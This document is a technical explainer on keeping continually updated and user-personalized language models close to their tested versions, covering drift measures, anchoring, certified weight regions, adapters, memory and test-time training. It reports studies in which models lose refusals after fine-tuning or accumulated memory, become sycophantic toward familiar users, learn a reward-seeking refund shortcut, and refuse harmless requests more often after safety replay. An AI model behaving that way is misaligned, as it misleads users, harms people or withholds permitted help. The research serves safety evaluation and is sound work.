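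If a model's top two answers to a question differ in probability by *g*, an update can reverse their order only if the KL divergence between its old and new answer distributions is at least *g*²/2. Reversing answers with probabilities of 60% and 30%, for instance, takes at least 0.045 nats. An update that keeps this divergence to 0.01 nats or less on every question can therefore change the model's top answer only where the gap is about 14 percentage points or less.

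Average KL is less informative for the mild updates a developer would want to release. Variants with an average KL of 0.01 to 0.03 nats had leakage ranging from 1.4% to 5.2%. Among variants with leakage below 6%, the rank correlation with leakage was 0.74 for average KL and 0.89 for a score that counted the questions with enough KL to change the answer. Usama and Qadir recommend using this score as a check during training, before a full audit.

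### Keeping an update close to the incumbent

Usama and Qadir tried the usual methods developers have for limiting side effects. The table shows their results for the update that taught Qwen2.5-7B to file science and technology news under Business. The middle column shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of those articles that the updated model filed there.

| Method | Intended change | Leakage |
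|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA training | +82.7 | 21.8% |
| Best of nine combinations of learning rate and training length | +81.5 | 12.1% |
| Adapter scaled down to a quarter | +35.8 | 4.4% |
| Penalty on the size of the weight change | +81.5 | 10.8% |
| Training also on 1,000 of the incumbent's own answers | +83.9 | 6.6% |
| KL penalty on general chat text | +83.9 | 19.8% |
| Anchoring, weaker | +84.3 | 1.6% |
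| Anchoring, stronger | +82.3 | 1.1% |

Another method penalized KL divergence on the update's training prompts, where the developer wanted behavior to change. At a low setting, it kept the intended change but still leaked about 4.5%. At a high setting, its leakage was low enough to certify, but the intended change shrank to 2.4 points.

Anchoring made all six medical, legal and policy updates certifiable. At each training step, it runs the incumbent and the model being trained on a batch of unlabeled prompts like those expected in use, then adds the KL divergence between their answers to the training loss. With the test questions in a fixed order, the 5% certificates took 200 to 1,750 out-of-scope requests.

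The anchor prompts have to match the format of the traffic. Multiple-choice questions from other sources worked nearly as well as questions from the same pool, but general chat text barely helped. Usama and Qadir used reinforcement learning to teach math to a model with 1.5 billion weights. The training also changed 36.3% of the model's short factual answers on other subjects. Multiple-choice anchors reduced this only to 29.4%, while adding written questions to the anchors reduced it to 12.3% and kept the full gain in math. By comparison, re-batching the unchanged model altered only 5.9% of answers.

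Anchoring can also reduce what the model learns. On 6,277 medical questions, the ordinary medical update raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while the anchored versions raised it by 1.5 to 2.2 points. Anchoring did not lower Llama's accuracy. Both models still learned the intended policy change, so anchoring seems to reduce mainly small improvements. That is a problem for a developer whose frequent updates each improve the model only slightly.

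When training changes all the weights, as Composer's does, anchoring needs smaller steps and more computing time. At the highest of three learning rates, anchored updates to Qwen still leaked 12% to 14%. With a tenth of that rate and 64 anchor prompts per step, leakage fell below 2%, but training took 21 to 23 minutes instead of less than 3. Even with anchoring, updates to a third model, Mistral-7B, could not be reliably certified.

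Even successful anchoring leaves far more behavioral change than the worst-case bounds allow. Anchored LoRA updates had an average out-of-scope KL of 0.003 to 0.028 nats, so some would exceed a 0.01-nat budget in a single update. Even the lowest average was about 100 times the level that would guarantee a 0.01% failure rate doesn't more than double. Anchoring can keep most ordinary decisions the same, but a developer still needs direct tests for rare and serious failures.

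### Why some reinforcement learning forgets less

Composer learns mostly from its own recent outputs. This on-policy training tends to change behavior less than training on answers written by someone else. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two by teaching a 3-billion-parameter model math, science or tool use. At similar performance on the new task, on-policy reinforcement learning preserved older abilities much better than supervised training on example answers.

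One experiment on the cause of forgetting trained a small image classifier to decide whether a digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so there were many ways to succeed. Supervised training pushed the classifier toward an arbitrary set of correct labels, while reinforcement learning let it keep the correct answers it already favored. KL divergence on the new task, which measures how far the classifier's outputs moved from the original model's, explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about recognizing clothing, a separate task. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

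When Shenfeld and colleagues instead used supervised training on the correct labels closest to the classifier's original behavior, the classifier forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model. On-policy training is one way to do that. It usually keeps the model close to the original because it raises or lowers the probability of replies the model already gives.

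In language models, KL on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. KL is useful because a developer can measure it without listing every old ability, but its relationship to forgetting is empirical and not guaranteed. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why the relationship holds or whether it extends to frontier models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker correlation of 0.52 between KL and the loss of other abilities, and in some cases a larger KL did not mean more forgetting.

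In all eight of Usama and Qadir's matched comparisons, on-policy reinforcement learning changed fewer out-of-scope decisions than supervised LoRA training did, but the share was still 5.0% to 27.3%. Adding anchors reduced that share to between 1.2% and 4.3%. Even a model that keeps its old abilities can learn new faults, such as Composer's evasive questions.

### Preserving refusals

Usama and Qadir's multiple-choice anchors had no measurable effect on how often the medical update changed refusals. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested methods aimed directly at refusals. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 harmless math problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests, averaged over three test sets.

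The most reliable method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), reduced this to 0.5%. DER stores harmful requests together with the scores the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token, and penalizes changes to those scores during later training. With DER, the model solved 22.0% of the math problems, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that seem most important for safety, did much worse. The model gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of harmful requests. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that weight changes predict forgetting poorly. In a separate experiment with programming data, the same method also cut the model's coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%.

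A third method, Learning without Forgetting, keeps the model's internal activations on the new training data close to the original ones. It needs no stored safety examples, and the unsafe rate was 2.7% after training on harmless math. But when Alssum and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training examples with harmful ones, the rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. This difference matters to developers who train on users' conversations, because they can't assume that all of them are harmless.

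DER needs little stored data. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, reducing the store from 250 safety examples to 50 raised the unsafe rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Excessive caution is a bigger problem. With 250 examples, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues think the repeated safety examples make the model more sensitive to anything resembling a harmful request. Their experiments covered only one round of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the model would keep refusing harmful requests, or become even more cautious, over hundreds of updates.

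## Can a safe region be certified for the weights?

A limit on how far a model's outputs may drift has to be checked again after every update, and each check covers only the prompts tested. A limit on the weights could avoid both problems. The developer would prove once that every set of weights in some region meets a specification, such as refusing at least 95% of a certain kind of dangerous request. The proof would then cover every update and every user-specific version whose weights stayed inside the region, regardless of the data or training method used.

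Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected region *T* that contains the current weights and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in *T*,

where θ′ is a possible set of weights and φ is a penalty for the model's answer to request *x* when the correct answer is *y*. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a right one has none, δ is the highest acceptable error rate.

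A single set of weights that passes the test is a valid region, but it allows no updates, so the developer wants the largest valid region possible.

### A model with two weights

A filter might give each request two scores, one for how much it concerns weapons and one for how much it asks for instructions. The filter multiplies the first score by a weight *a* and the second by a weight *b*, and refuses the request if the results add up to at least 1.

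The specification has three cases. The filter should answer a history question about weapons, with features (1, 0), and a request for a cake recipe, with features (0, 1). It should refuse a request for instructions for building a weapon, with features (1, 1). These cases require *a* < 1, *b* < 1 and *a* + *b* ≥ 1. On a graph of *a* against *b*, the acceptable weights form a triangle with an area of 0.5.

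The largest upright rectangle that fits in this triangle has both weights between 0.5 and 1, so its area is 0.25. The rectangle is easy to check because the dangerous request's total is lowest at the bottom-left corner, where it is exactly 1.

Suppose the filter's weights are (0.8, 0.8) and an update would change them to (0.6, 0.2). The total for the dangerous request would fall to 0.8, and the filter would answer it. Projection prevents this by moving the update to the nearest point in the rectangle, (0.6, 0.5), where the total is 1.1. An update to (0.9, 0.3) would have been acceptable, with a total of 1.2, but projection still moves it to (0.9, 0.5). Because the rectangle is such a simple shape, it leaves out half of the acceptable weights.

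Now the developer adds a requirement to refuse a vaguer request for weapon instructions, with features (1, 0.5). With both weights still below 1, the largest rectangle that meets this requirement has *a* at or above 0.75 and *b* at or above 0.5. To meet both requirements, the weights have to stay where the two rectangles overlap, an area of 0.125. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues likewise compute a region for each successive task and keep later updates inside the intersection. Updates don't use up the region as they would a drift budget, but each new requirement can shrink it.

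### From two weights to a network

In a real network, the acceptable weights form an irregular shape with one dimension per weight, and finding the largest connected region is intractable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore consider only simple shapes. A box gives each weight a lower and an upper limit, so projection only has to clip each weight to those limits. A zonotope is roughly a slanted box, which can follow a trade-off between weights such as *a* + *b* ≥ 1.

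Nobody can test every point in a box, so the method uses interval bound propagation. For each test case, it works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest values each internal number could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, no model in the box can get that case wrong. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally.

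The resulting limits are always safe but often too pessimistic. Suppose an internal number lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later layer subtracts it from itself. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this grow as networks get deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may become effectively frozen, because even small changes there make the calculated output range very wide.

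The largest box is also not always the most useful. In one search by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the boxes that left the most room to learn a second task appeared early. After that, the search mostly widened the limits on weights that barely affected the output. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when the next update arrives.

Knowing what the model will have to learn helps much more. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a network whose weights were confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. The best method that used no data from the second task raised this to 39%, and using a sample of that data to choose the box raised it to 73%. The developer of a coding model could use recent user interactions as the sample, but if users' needs then changed, the box might not contain weights that met the new needs.

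### What the guarantee depends on

The definition concerns the average over all requests of a given kind, but a developer has only a sample. For penalties between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for this with a margin of √(ln(1/β)/(2*N*)), where *N* is the number of independent cases and β is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With 1,000 cases and a 5% chance of a wrong certificate, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying an error rate below 10% requires a worst-case error rate below 6.1% on the sample. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to 1.2 points.

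The developer needs this margin only once, because the calculation already assumes the worst weights in the box for every case. But if the same cases also helped to shape the box, the result will look better than it should, so the developer has to use new ones.

Certifying a failure rate below 0.01% with interval arithmetic requires ruling out a failure on each of about 30,000 cases. Pessimistic limits are therefore most likely to prevent certification when safety requirements are strictest.

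The guarantee also applies only to the kind of request in the sample and to a property someone has written down. A certified box for refusals would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery. The definition does not require the model to learn its new task well either, since the new data could be anything.

### How large are the certified models?

For the digit experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, with at most tens of thousands of weights in total. The network learned the ten digits two at a time. It did about as well at telling all ten apart as networks trained with standard methods for reducing forgetting, and it also had a guaranteed minimum accuracy. For the photograph experiments, they used a larger network, ResNet18, but updated and certified only the part on top of its frozen layers.

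They also tested what they call foundation model fine-tuning. They froze commercial models that turn text into lists of numbers, then trained a single linear layer, with only a few thousand weights, on those numbers to detect hate speech or judge sentiment. The layer kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on its original dataset after updates on others, though it sometimes learned slightly less as a result.

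This could be practical for a company that retrains a small classifier on top of a fixed model, but it is very far from certifying all the weights of a model like Composer. Even the 27-billion-weight open model that edited itself in Fan and colleagues' math study is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the digit network. Basic interval bound propagation also needs activation functions that never decrease, and many language models use functions that dip before they rise. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say there are ways around that requirement, but the bounds also grow more pessimistic with depth, which seems a much harder problem.

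### InterContiNet

The idea of confining weights to a box is a few years older. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, introduced InterContiNet, which first trains a network on one task in the usual way. It then puts an interval around each weight and shrinks the intervals until it can guarantee a chosen share of the network's accuracy. Training on the next task must stay inside those intervals and produces smaller ones within them.

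In an experiment on pictures of clothing, a network with about 480,000 weights reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. When the share of that accuracy to be preserved was set to 95%, accuracy on the first task's training pictures could never fall below about 90.5%. When the share was set to 5%, the guaranteed minimum was only about 4.8%, yet accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. Because worst-case guarantees can be far below typical results, it is hard to decide how much learning to give up for them.

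A model trained with such a guarantee can still learn very poorly. Wołczyk and colleagues also taught AlexNet, an older image network, to recognize ten kinds of photograph, two at a time. After the last pair, it identified 19.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 82.7% when it trained on all ten kinds together. A model that knew one pair perfectly and nothing else would have scored 20%. The standard methods in the comparison did even worse, so the guarantee was not the main cause of the low accuracy, but it didn't prevent it.

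Wołczyk and colleagues calculated their guarantees on training data and made no allowance for new examples. They also warn that a long series of tasks could shrink the region to nothing, although their network was still learning at the end of a 20-task experiment. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add that allowance and look for a large valid region instead of accepting any valid one. In their tests, InterContiNet's intervals often collapsed.

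### Certified safety for agents in small worlds

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified boxes to reinforcement learning, where a policy network chooses an agent's actions. In the game Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of ice while avoiding holes. SafeAdapt starts from labels that mark every move that could lead into a hole as unsafe. It then finds a box of weights in which the policy always picks a safe move from every square where an unsafe one is possible.

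With *M* safe moves, the policy's most likely move is safe if their combined probability is above *M*/(1 + *M*). For example, if three of four moves are safe and their combined probability is above 75%, at least one of them must have a probability above 25%, while the unsafe move has less than 25%. To produce the certificate, the method uses interval bound propagation to confirm that the combined probability stays above this threshold throughout the box.

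Anisimov and colleagues then moved the holes and retrained the policy. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with Elastic Weight Consolidation, which sets no hard limit on weight changes. The table shows how often each policy still chose safe actions on the squares next to the original holes, and how often it solved the new layout.

| Method | Safe choices, 4×4 grid | Safe choices, 8×8 grid | New layout solved, 4×4 | New layout solved, 8×8 |
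|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 53% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 67% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

SafeAdapt needs no sampling margin because a small grid has few enough squares to check them all. A chatbot can receive far too many different prompts for this. The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action. Chatbots often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a policy that sampled this way could pass the three-in-four test and still make an unsafe move 24% of the time. The Frozen Lake policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units, or roughly 6,000 weights on the smaller grid.

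### Keeping the released file recoverable

In-cell learning offers a different guarantee and works on much larger models. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a language model that its developer has released in a compressed 4-bit format. The file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus one scale per block of weights. Many nearby values round to the same code, and in-cell learning changes each weight only within the interval that rounds to its stored code.

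For example, suppose the available values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A stored weight of 0.3 can move anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 and still round back to 0.3. If an update raises it to 0.34, rounding recovers the released value, but at 0.36 it would round to 0.4 and the recovered file would differ from the released one.

Liu and colleagues' training method, CellFill, sets each weight to

*w* = *ŵ* + *M* tanh(*u*),

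where *ŵ* is the released value, *M* is the distance to the nearer edge of the interval, less a small margin, and *u* is a number that training can change freely. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the weight can't leave its interval. The update is a separate file, 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for models with 27 to 31 billion weights, and removing it restores the release exactly.

A model can learn a lot in this space. One update to a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights raised its score from 1.6% to 95.7% on 507 questions about facts it mostly lacked. But its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 28.7 to 48.3 on unrelated passages.

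Liu and colleagues also ran a full cycle on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. They taught it six batches of 500 facts, repeating part of the earlier material alongside each new batch. In the run that included standard benchmarks, the model ended up retaining at least 94% of what it had first learned from each earlier batch. After each batch, rounding recovered the current file's code for all 6.9 billion weights that the method covers. The benchmark scores still fell, as the table shows. Each score comes from 600 questions and has a standard error of about 2 points.

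| Benchmark | Released model | After one batch | After six batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (science questions) | 78.7 | 78.5 | 74.3 |
| ARC-challenge (harder science questions) | 55.8 | 56.3 | 52.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 67.7 | 59.5 | 54.0 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 68.8 | 70.0 | 64.2 |

With the rounding limits, the model lost 13.7 points on HellaSwag, almost as many as the 14.5 it lost in a comparison run without them. By the end of the comparison run, 29% of the weights had left their intervals. Confining the weights to their intervals therefore kept the file recoverable but did little to protect the model's HellaSwag score.

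The space also runs out, because each batch at this scale left about 64–72% of the space available before it. If a model kept 70% of its space after every update, about 3% would remain after ten. To make more space, Liu and colleagues twice rounded the updated weights into a new file, which changed about a third of the codes each time. After that, rounding recovered the new file instead of the vendor's original. Even with the extra space, the share of new facts that the model learned fell from 76% in the first batch to 38% in the sixth.

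Liu and colleagues say they do not claim that the release's validation transfers to the updated model. The rounding check would give the same result for an update full of deliberately misleading facts. They therefore advise auditors to repeat the behavioral tests on the weights that users get.

In one extreme case, training had gone badly wrong on a model with 4 billion weights, and its perplexity had risen from 24 to about 7,100. Clipping every weight back into its rounding interval raised the perplexity to 2.1 million. Rounding the clipped weights would still have recovered the released file, but the model was useless.

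### Small changes, recoverable weights and preserved behavior

The size of a change in the weights does not determine how much the model's behavior changes. The two-weight filter only just refuses the request for weapon instructions when both weights are 0.5, and it answers the request if either weight drops to 0.49. Much larger changes can leave the outputs the same. A model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same outputs as one that multiplies it by 6 and then by 1, though the next update may affect the two models differently.

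Recoverability means being able to get the tested version back, which a saved checkpoint already allows after an update of any size. In-cell learning also lets someone with both the updated weights and the released file confirm that the weights came from that file. This helps with rollback and version tracking, but until someone rolls the update back, people are using a model whose behavior may have changed.

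A regression suite is meant to check that behavior is preserved. Of these methods, only a certified region turns a limit on weights into a guarantee about behavior, and that guarantee covers one written specification and one kind of request. So far it has worked for small networks and for small layers on top of frozen networks. A developer who updates a whole language model can use weight limits to make rollback easier, but still has to test what the updated model does.

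## How far can one user's version drift from the tested model?

When every user has a different version, a developer may have millions of models to check. Each starts from the same shared weights, and the user's adapter, stored memory and any test-time updates then change how it behaves.

| Part | What it changes | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The weights, for every request | Until someone retrains or removes it | Unload it |
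| Stored memory | What the model reads before it answers | Across conversations, until someone deletes it | Delete or edit entries |
| Test-time updates | Some of the weights, during one task | Usually until the task or document ends | Restore the original values, usually automatically |

An adapter is easy to remove, but only as a whole. Unloading it restores the shared weights exactly but also discards everything useful the adapter had learned. Stored memory is usually text, so a person or a program can read it and delete a single bad entry. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much greater when nobody can read what an agent has learned and nothing limits how far it can move from the tested checkpoint. One drawback of text is that an agent can easily copy its memory files to other agents.

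Deleting a memory may also fail to remove the habit it caused if the provider has already trained the user's adapter on conversations that the memory influenced.

### Training on harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals, though less than training on harmful ones. People who deliberately teach a model with harmful data can therefore weaken its refusals more than ordinary users do by accident.

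Even accidental damage can be large. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly every harmful request and trained them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the retrained model complied with 85.7% of harmful requests. A similar amount of training reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10%, so a suite of mostly capability tests would have shown a much milder problem.

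Guo and colleagues found that random examples did about as much damage as examples chosen because they conflicted strongly with the safety training, or because they hardly conflicted with it. A provider therefore probably couldn't prevent the damage by filtering a few unusual examples out of each user's data.

The retrained models still seemed to recognize harmful requests. Guo and colleagues checked, layer by layer, whether a model's internal state favored words that begin a refusal or words that begin a compliant answer. The signal for refusing still grew in the later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and went higher. Refusals also became more sensitive to small weight changes. In one part of the last layer, that sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for answers to science questions.

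This would explain why the damage was easy to repair. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the reply with a refusal-like phrase cut harmful compliance by 50% without changing the weights. Training an adapter instead of all the weights gave some protection, but less as the training data grew. A long-standing user's adapter could therefore be less safe than a new user's, even if neither user has harmful intent.

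Other experiments found much less harm. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four open models on five harmless datasets, using four settings for each. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then improved. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was less safe on average. An adapter that updates continually might still spend time in the less safe early stage, and a test of the finished adapter would miss this.

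They also found that some apparent harm was a measurement error. After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model often answered unsafe prompts with a single letter, and the automatic judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used chat models that companies had released. Alssum and colleagues did the safety training themselves, and their model lost many of its refusals after math training. Guo and colleagues also did their own safety training for the model they analyzed most closely. Company safety training may be harder to undo, but none of these experiments tested that directly. A provider can't assume that harmless data will either preserve refusals or destroy them.

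### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, published by Betley, Tan and colleagues in 2025, the examples were insecure computer code. Training only an adapter can cause it, as in the runs that Nghiem and colleagues monitored. Some settings can mostly hide the misbehavior, as happened with Kaplan's medical-advice model until he switched reasoning off.

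Repairs may be incomplete, though the evidence is thin. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about images. After narrow training, the model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and an automatic judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless examples, its answer was judgmental and stereotyped, with a score of 55. The first answer may reflect confusion more than misalignment, like the single-letter replies that the other judge scored wrongly.

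It is unclear how often ordinary use would cause emergent misalignment. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that Betley and colleagues chose insecure examples on purpose. A programmer who accepted insecure edits for months might accidentally give an adapter similar data, but their data would also contain a lot of good code, which could dilute the effect.

### Memory that builds up

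Stored memory can weaken refusals without changing any weights. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of ordinary software problems and had it write down strategies for later use. They then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the stored strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

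The baseline was an agent with an empty memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the drop in refusals or whether any long block of coding advice would have. Either way, running a suite on a new account would have given misleading results for this agent. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

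An agent can also learn bad shortcuts from its records. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and the feedback they had received, then a request for which the previously successful action was wrong. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and advised deep breathing. Seven models made this kind of mistake in 71.8% of cases on average, and none made it without the memory. The cases were designed to mislead, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real memories cause such mistakes.

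The change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 customer service exchanges and tested the agent with ten requests after every ten exchanges. Its safety held steady until the test at round 60, where it collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with good ratings. A test at round 50 would have given little warning. By contrast, models that changed their weights by training on tasks they had written themselves lost safety gradually over 200 steps.

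Some agents store tools as well as text. In another test, agents wrote a small program for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar task in which the files might be malicious. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of runs were unsafe, because the saved program had a flaw or because the agent used it without a necessary check. Reading an agent's notes would not reveal these problems, so the provider would have to test the saved programs too.

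### Agreeing with a familiar user

Memory can make a model more sycophantic even if it still refuses dangerous requests. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

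| Model | Sycophantic answers without memory | Estimated change with a memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |

When the first three models received the full conversations instead of a profile, sycophancy rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that came with the profile may have mattered more than the information about the user. Llama 4 Scout, however, became 25 points more sycophantic with the full conversations. A developer therefore can't assume that one kind of memory is safe because another is.

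A larger experiment found a smaller average effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim that invited the model to agree. They counted only agreement that the facts or the situation didn't justify. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

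A profile of a different person had little effect, so a suite that attached random profiles to its questions could miss the problem. The effect was also small when 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the message, with a rate only 2.4 points higher than with no personalization. Two users with identical profiles could therefore get different behavior because one has been talking to the model for longer.

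### Training during a task

Test-time updates usually last for the shortest time. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapt a language model while it reads a long document. The model reads the document in blocks, typically of 512 or 1,024 tokens. It processes each block with its current weights, then changes one matrix in certain layers:

*W*′ = *W* + η*V*ᵀ*Z*.

Here *Z* contains the layer's internal values for the block, *V* represents the tokens that came next, and η controls the size of the change. If a similar passage appears later, the changed matrix makes the words that followed the earlier passage more likely. The matrix returns to its original values when a new document begins. TTT-E2E, the method in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), also learns by predicting the next token in each block.

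The reported gains from test-time updates are modest and appear mostly on long inputs. On RULER, a benchmark of long-input tasks, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights scored 78.7% on inputs of 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3% for a copy that had the same extra training but no test-time updates. At 256,000 tokens the scores were 43.9% and 41.7%, and at 4,000 tokens the updates made almost no difference. Feng and colleagues' main experiments measured language modeling, common sense and performance on long inputs, but not refusals.

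Little is known about safety after test-time training, and most of the evidence comes from small open models. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method that trains a model without giving it the correct answers. The model answers each question many times, treats the most common answer as correct and learns to give it more often. Unlike Feng and colleagues' updates, these updates carry over from one question to the next.

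Khattar and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on competition math problems for 250 steps, and its score rose from 24.0% to 37.7%. They also measured how often five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, gave harmful answers to three sets of prompts designed to get past refusals. The rate changed by between −6 and +2 points in 14 of the 15 comparisons and fell by 30 points in the other. Learning from math alone therefore left the safety results about the same or better.

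The result changed when Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless instruction-following prompts to the math problems. On one of the three sets, harmful answers rose by 2 to 16 points, depending on the model. They argue that rewarding a model for following instructions also makes it more willing to follow harmful ones. We would learn little about a general assistant from a test after math training alone, because the assistant's users mostly give it instructions.

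Updating a model on a single request can also make it less safe. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that training briefly on the plain text of a harmful request raised the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer in ten tries from 4% to 17% on average. It barely affected models with 32 and 70 billion weights.

Resetting the weights keeps such a change from reaching the next task, but it doesn't undo what the agent did before the reset. Any note or program the agent saved while its weights were different stays in the user's memory.

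### When the parts affect each other

These experiments mostly changed one part at a time, while a real user's version may combine all of these changes. Adding up the separate effects could therefore misestimate the combined effect. An adapter that makes a model more agreeable could also make it rely more on a flattering memory profile, or safety examples in the adapter's training data could offset some of the harm from memory.

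Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a system's answer affects what the user does next, and the system then learns from that reaction. Suppose two people with identical versions ask the same question and get the same flattering answer, which one accepts and the other objects to. If both versions learn from those reactions, they will probably answer the next question differently, and the difference can grow with each exchange.

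Shared memory could spread one user's drift to others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the early example of several coding agents working on the same task and reading the same instruction file. If one agent saves a bad shortcut there, the others can pick it up without the experience that produced it. If a company gives each employee a separate adapter but keeps one shared memory, many different versions of the model could all develop the same fault at once.

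## How can millions of user-specific versions be tested?

If 10 million users each have a different version, no single test result describes the product. The developer has to test a sample of the versions and use the results to estimate how the rest behave.

The easiest figure to estimate is the average failure rate, the chance that a random request from a random user fails. But an average of 0.1% could mean that every version fails once in 1,000 requests, or that 1% of versions fail once in 10 and the others never do. The second case is much worse for the affected users, who would number 100,000 out of 10 million. A developer may therefore prefer to decide what failure rate is too high and limit the share of versions that exceed it. Random sampling can't support the strongest claim, which would be about the worst version, because a sample of 300 has only a 0.003% chance of including any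 particular user.

### Sampling versions, then prompts

To estimate the share of bad versions, the developer can run a set of prompts on a random sample of versions. If all 300 versions in a sample pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all versions would fail. The number of users hardly affects this percentage, but with 10 million users, about 100,000 people could still have a bad version.

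This assumes that the test always recognizes a bad version. But if each version gets 300 independent prompts, for 90,000 runs in total, a version that fails on 1% of requests still has about a 5% chance of passing them all. The table shows what the developer could conclude, with 95% confidence, if all 90,000 runs succeeded.

| Failure rate within a version | Chance that 300 prompts reveal it | Largest share of versions that could be this bad | Users affected, out of 10 million |
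|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 95% | 1.0% | 105,000 |
| 0.1% or more | 26% | 3.8% | 383,000 |
| 0.01% or more | 3% | 34% | 3.4 million |

The best way to divide 90,000 tests among versions depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the developer tests 300 versions with 300 prompts each and sees no failures, it can only conclude that the average failure rate is below about 1%, because the sample could have missed the 1% of versions that always fail. If it tests 90,000 versions with one prompt each and sees no failures, it can conclude that the average is below about 0.003%, but it learns very little about how failures are spread among users.

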